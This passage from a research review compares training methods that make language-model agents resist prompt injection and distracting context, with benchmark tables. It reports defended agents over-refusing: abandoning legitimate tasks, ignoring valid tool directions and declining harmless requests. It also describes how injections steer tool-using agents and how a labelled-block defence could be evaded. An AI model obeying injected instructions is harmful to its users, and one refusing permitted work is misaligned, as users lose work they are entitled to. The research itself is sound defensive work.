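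Noam Razin and colleagues had already studied this effect, known as likelihood displacement, in general preference tuning. The derivation shows that DPO allows it, but not how often it happens when a model is trained to resist injections.

### How far each method moves the model

Dhouib and colleagues trained copies of Gemma with SFT, DPO and self-distillation on the same 5,000 tool-use examples containing injections to measure how much each method changes the model's ordinary behaviour.

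In self-distillation, a model learns from a frozen copy of itself. The frozen copy reads the clean prompt, and the copy in training reads either the clean prompt or the same prompt with an injection added. At each word, training pushes the second copy to give every possible next word the probability that the frozen copy gave it. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(q\,\Vert\,p) = \sum_{w} q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}$$

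where $q$ holds the frozen copy's probabilities and $p$ those of the copy in training. It is zero only if the two agree exactly, so the training target is the model's own behaviour in the absence of an attack.

The researchers then gave the trained models 500 ordinary questions, with no tools or injections, that the original Gemma had answered correctly. They fed each trained model Gemma's original answer and computed the same divergence at each word.

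| Method | 5,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| Self-distillation | 0.0010 | 0.0016 |

If the original model gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10%, a divergence of 0.044 would correspond to a shift to about 79% and 21%, and a divergence of 0.001 to about 89% and 11%. Dhouib and colleagues caution that this drift need not be what causes the loss of ability. The drift does show that teaching a model to resist injections can change how it answers unrelated questions.

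### Agents that stop trusting their tools

The same team noticed that defended agents sometimes completed most of a legitimate task and then stopped. In one case, a user asks an agent to change an account password, and the service emails a verification code. The undefended Gemma reads the code from the inbox and finishes the job. The defended model asks the user for the code, although it was told to complete the task without further help.

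Dhouib and colleagues suggest that models learn a shortcut from the training data, which is to ignore directions in tool outputs. Following these directions is always wrong in the prompts with injections, and little else in the data rewards following legitimate ones. The researchers give seven examples of tasks where Gemma needs to follow a legitimate direction. The SFT version left all seven unfinished, and the SecAlign++ version left four. The researchers picked these tasks to illustrate the failure and say they don't show how common it is.

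RAISED, their own defence, combines self-distillation with data designed to prevent this shortcut. The frozen model generates a small simulated environment with working tools, a user request, and a program that checks whether the request has been met. It must then solve the task itself. Many of the tasks require acting on a tool's output, such as an error message that names the correct record. The frozen model also writes the injections, without seeing the user's request. The final set has 10,000 solved tasks.

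Another experiment on Gemma separates the effects of the data and the method. It compares RAISED's tasks with Glaive, a public set of synthetic tool-use conversations to which the researchers added injections. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, then the attack success rate, both in per cent.

| Training data | Method | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undefended | 84.5 / 39.5 | 61.7 / 53.4 |
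| Glaive | SFT | 73.2 / 0.5 | 17.5 / 1.5 |
| Glaive | DPO | 79.1 / 1.8 | 48.6 / 2.3 |
| Glaive | Self-distillation | 80.1 / 1.1 | 55.5 / 2.1 |
| RAISED's own tasks | DPO | 82.2 / 1.0 | 55.6 / 1.6 |
| RAISED's own tasks | Self-distillation | 83.5 / 1.0 | 60.0 / 1.6 |

Every method nearly eliminated the attacks, so the methods differ in how much they reduced the model's other abilities. After SFT on Glaive, the agent finished fewer than a fifth of AgentDyn's tasks. Switching from Glaive to RAISED's tasks raised DPO's AgentDyn score by 7 points, as much as switching from DPO to self-distillation did on Glaive. With RAISED's tasks, the 4.4-point gap between DPO and self-distillation could well be due to chance, because each figure is an average of three training runs that varied by 2 to 3 points.

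Much of the new data's benefit came from tasks that require trusting a tool. When the researchers stopped steering the generator towards such tasks, self-distillation scored 80.8% and 56.7%, about the same as with Glaive. This agrees with the OLMo 2 retraining results on preference tuning, where changing a small share of the pairs removed most of the damage.

### Results on three models, and with longer training

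The main comparison covers Gemma, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and Qwen3.8-27B. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed with no attack, the share completed under attack, and the attack success rate.

| Model | Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 84.5 / 64.0 / 39.5 | 61.7 / 55.5 / 53.4 |
| | SecAlign++ | 77.3 / 74.8 / 1.1 | 45.6 / 46.2 / 1.0 |
| | RAISED | 83.5 / 80.5 / 1.0 | 60.0 / 55.5 / 1.6 |
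| Nemotron | None | 48.5 / 39.9 / 11.7 | 25.0 / 19.6 / 17.6 |
| | SecAlign++ | 50.2 / 47.7 / 4.0 | 22.2 / 20.7 / 7.8 |
| | RAISED | 50.2 / 46.4 / 0.5 | 25.0 / 25.4 / 1.9 |
| Qwen | None | 88.7 / 80.0 / 5.8 | 66.7 / 64.8 / 4.2 |
| | SecAlign++ | 88.7 / 84.2 / 1.9 | 70.0 / 67.0 / 1.5 |
| | RAISED | 87.3 / 84.1 / 0.9 | 68.3 / 65.1 / 0.1 |

RAISED's advantage is clearest on Gemma. On Qwen, which was already hard to attack, both defences helped a little and neither did noticeable harm. Wrapping every tool output in special marks and telling the model not to follow instructions inside them worked about as well on Qwen, without any training. With this method, Qwen completed 89.7% of AgentDojo's tasks when not under attack, and 0.9% of attacks succeeded. The same method didn't help Gemma, where attacks succeeded slightly more often (43.9%).

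The comparison with SecAlign++ isn't quite even, because RAISED used twice as many training examples. Dhouib and colleagues stopped SecAlign++ at about 5,000 examples because further training damaged the models. They also report results for Nemotron trained on twice that amount.

| Nemotron | Undefended | SecAlign++, 5,000 examples | SecAlign++, 10,000 examples | RAISED, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
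| Attack success, AgentDojo | 11.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Attack success, AgentDyn | 17.6 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 49.5 | 48.3 | 42.8 | 49.6 |
| Mathematics (Minerva) | 76.5 | 75.0 | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 67.8 | 64.6 | 13.4 | 66.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 87.2 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 86.6 |

The attack rates alone gave no reason to stop training. The model's MBPP score collapsed, but the model probably didn't forget how to program, since its score on the other programming test hardly changed. A change in how it formats its answers might be enough to fail MBPP's automatic checks. The losses in mathematics and general knowledge are more likely to reflect a real decline in ability.

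### Rewarding the model for finding the useful part

Besides injected orders, distractors include irrelevant documents, chat histories and hard negatives. To reduce the effect of these other distractors, Lee and colleagues trained three of the models from NoisyBench on a new dataset, NoisyInstruct. Some of its questions come with a distractor, some with a hint containing useful information, and some with both.

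They tried SFT as well as reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. Then they added a second reward, the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). The model must copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning, and a judge model checks that part against the known reference. The reward therefore depends on whether the model picked the right source as well as whether its answer is right.

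Each cell below gives the average score with random documents, random chat histories and hard negatives, in that order.

| Model | Before | SFT | Reward for the answer only | With RARE added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.7 / 34.8 / 24.6 | 21.2 / 21.7 / 16.7 | 38.1 / 39.2 / 31.5 | 44.6 / 40.8 / 33.4 |
| Llama 8B (trained on R1 output) | 11.6 / 23.0 / 6.3 | 8.9 / 17.4 / 14.7 | 19.5 / 21.6 / 23.4 | 23.9 / 26.5 / 25.6 |
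| Qwen3-30B | 45.5 / 49.4 / 41.6 | 32.1 / 34.6 / 27.5 | 46.2 / 50.3 / 42.3 | 47.6 / 50.5 / 44.4 |

One figure in this table differs from the paper's. Lee and colleagues print 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents after RARE, which would be by far the largest gain for that model. The harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row is about 44.6. Even that average depends heavily on one dataset of logic problems, where the score rose from 15.9 to 33.4. Without that rise, the average would be about 39, barely above the 38.1 from rewarding answers alone.

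RARE's results on individual datasets are more convincing than its averages. Rewarding answers alone improved Qwen3-4B on only one of nine tests of answering from retrieved documents. With RARE added, the model improved on its starting point in seven, so RARE seems to teach some skill at telling useful text from useless. The 30-billion-parameter model gained only 1 to 3 points, and the method needs a reference for every question that identifies the useful information.

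SFT made the models worse in eight of the nine conditions. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites a model's earlier abilities. Zhang and colleagues seemingly found the opposite, but they trained models to imitate a few thousand carefully chosen answers from strong reasoning models, and their test distractors closely matched those in the training data. SFT can evidently teach a model to ignore a recognisable kind of injection, but it was poor at teaching the broader skill of judging what is relevant.

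### Practice at recovering from bad reasoning

The methods described so far put the distractor in the prompt. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, instead corrupt the model's own chain of thought. They argue that ordinary RLVR never teaches a model when to distrust what it has already written. This is similar to the explanation that models get distracted because they are trained on clean prompts.

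One model plays two roles. The researchers take one of its correct solutions to a maths problem that it solves four times out of four, cut the solution off at some point, and remove the next tenth or so of the text. In the first role, the model rewrites the missing part so that it reads smoothly but misleads. In the second, it has to continue from the corrupted text and still reach the right answer. The model earns a reward in each role when it fails in the other, so the corruptions get harder to recover from as it gets better at recovering.

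At first the model almost never recovers. Each attempt gets credit relative to its group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by showing the model the original text next to the corrupted version and asking it to write a short correction. They then train it to produce that correction when it sees only the corrupted version.

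The table shows accuracy on school maths problems after GPT-5 corrupted the reasoning. GPT-5 wrote none of the corruptions used to train these models, but it did write the corrections used to train one version of each model. The last two columns show accuracy without corruption.

| Model | Before | Self-play only | With GPT-5's corrections | With the model's own corrections | Clean, before | Clean, after |
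|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4 | 34.4 | 52.7 | 95.6 | 58.7 | 70.3 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3 | 36.7 | 56.0 | 98.6 | 67.9 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 40.5 | 61.4 | 98.2 | 77.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 66.9 | 98.7 | 84.9 | 93.7 |

The model learned much more from its own corrections than from GPT-5's. The researchers think this is because GPT-5's wording is unlikely for the smaller model, so learning it takes a larger change to the weights. The version trained on GPT-5's corrections also lost more accuracy on TruthfulQA, an unrelated test of factual questions. RAISED relies on the same idea, and in the DPO experiments by Wang and colleagues, the safest models were those that wrote both answers in each pair themselves. Training a model on targets in its own words seems to harm its other abilities less.

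The starting scores look surprisingly low. Von Recum and colleagues found that models mostly recover from changes to their reasoning, but these models recovered less than 15% of the time on problems they had just solved four times in a row. GPT-5 wrote the corruptions in this test to mislead, which explains some of the difference. Odder still, Qwen3-4B got only 19.8% right on lightly reworded versions of multiple-choice questions it had solved four times out of four. The questions have five options, so guessing would have done as well. The improvement is probably real, but its size depends on a baseline lower than other work would predict.

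### Practice at overriding unsafe reasoning

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, apply a similar idea to safety. They first showed how easily the opening of a chain of thought steers the rest. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on R1's output gave safe answers to 57.8% of a set of harmful requests. Replacing the first 200 words of its reasoning with those of a less safe model lowered the figure to 45.1%, while using the opening of a safer model's reasoning raised it to 71.2%.

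The RECAP training method deliberately starts some of the model's attempts with bad reasoning, which leans towards helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model has to move away from the bad reasoning to earn it. The model gets no credit or blame for the supplied reasoning itself. The 5,000 training prompts included 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 maths problems with ordinary reasoning.

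Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with the same reinforcement learning without the planted reasoning, on the Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. On average, RECAP scored 12.3 points higher for safety on plainly harmful requests and 21.0 points higher on jailbreaks. Maths scores didn't fall, and the models used about as many tokens as before. The models trained with RECAP revised their reasoning more often.

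These are failures to refuse, so the result is most relevant to distractor-triggered compliance. A model that habitually rechecks where its reasoning is heading might also detect that it has started on an injected puzzle, but that would need to be tested separately.

### Robustness, usefulness and over-refusal

A defended model can stop doing useful work or refuse things it should do, and the attack success rate measures neither failure. Defenses that don't involve training can cause either one. PromptGuard 2, a small classifier from Meta, deletes any tool output that it flags as containing an injection. On AgentDojo it cut the attack success rate against Gemma from 39.5% to 16.1%. But the share of tasks that Gemma finished under attack fell from 64.0% to 42.9%, since deleting a poisoned email also deletes whatever the user needed from it. Repeating the user's request after every tool output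 cut Gemma's score on an attack-free test of multi-step tool use from 57.0% to 33.0%.

Training that punishes only one kind of mistake produces the same sort of loss. Peng and colleagues found that SFT on safety data alone made models safer but less willing to answer harmless requests that sound risky. RECAP improved both safety and helpfulness, scoring 7.8 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on helpfulness for such requests. This is presumably because its data contain both kinds of mistake, so neither refusing everything nor helping with everything earns a high reward. Developers still have to choose what share of prompts contain planted reasoning and how long that reasoning is, because both affect the balance between safety and over-refusal.

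RAISED's tool tasks serve the same purpose for agents. The undefended Gemma follows too many instructions from its tools and the SFT version follows too few, so the training data includes cases where following a tool's instruction is right. RAISED lowered attack success on Gemma by 38 to 52 points and task completion by only 1 to 2 points. These results suggest that a model can resist injection without a large loss of usefulness.

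Even the least demanding methods have drawbacks. RAISED only preserves what the model would have done without the attack, so it also preserves the model's mistakes. It also needs a pass of the frozen model over every training example, which takes under an hour for these models but would require much more compute for the largest ones.

### Distractors the training did not include

The evidence that protection carries over to new distractors is weakest for the puzzles that prompted this line of work. Zhang and colleagues tested their defended models on three puzzle types, all of which were in the training data. Their injections also share a distinctive block labeled as a hidden instruction. A model could do well by learning to skip anything in such a block, which an attacker could get around by leaving out the label. A fairer test would leave one puzzle type out of training, present the injections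 in a different format, and include plain commands with no puzzle.

Lee and colleagues' training and test distractors came from different sources but were of the same three kinds. The self-play models did better on reworded questions and at finding errors in other people's solutions, neither of which was part of the training game. Both tasks involve spotting something wrong in a text, which the game teaches. RECAP's gains held up on types of jailbreak not seen in training, and against attackers who repeatedly reset the model's reasoning to an unsafe start.

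SecAlign++ and RAISED have the best evidence of transfer, because both were tested on attacks from independent benchmarks. But those attacks are fixed texts that nobody adapted to the defended models. Dhouib and colleagues tried a tool that learns to write injections by trial and error against a particular model. In most set-ups it never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from and didn't improve. They rightly don't count this as evidence of robustness, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

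No experiment here trained a model against one kind of distractor and tested it on a very different kind, such as training on injected orders and testing on irrelevant passages. Gupta and colleagues' classifier recognised some kinds of clutter only if it had been trained on them, which suggests that the transfer might be poor. None of the later methods has been tested on Zhang and colleagues' puzzles either. RAISED would be the most informative to test, because it trains a model to act as if the injection weren't there, which SFT on 5,100 examples failed to achieve on IFEval.
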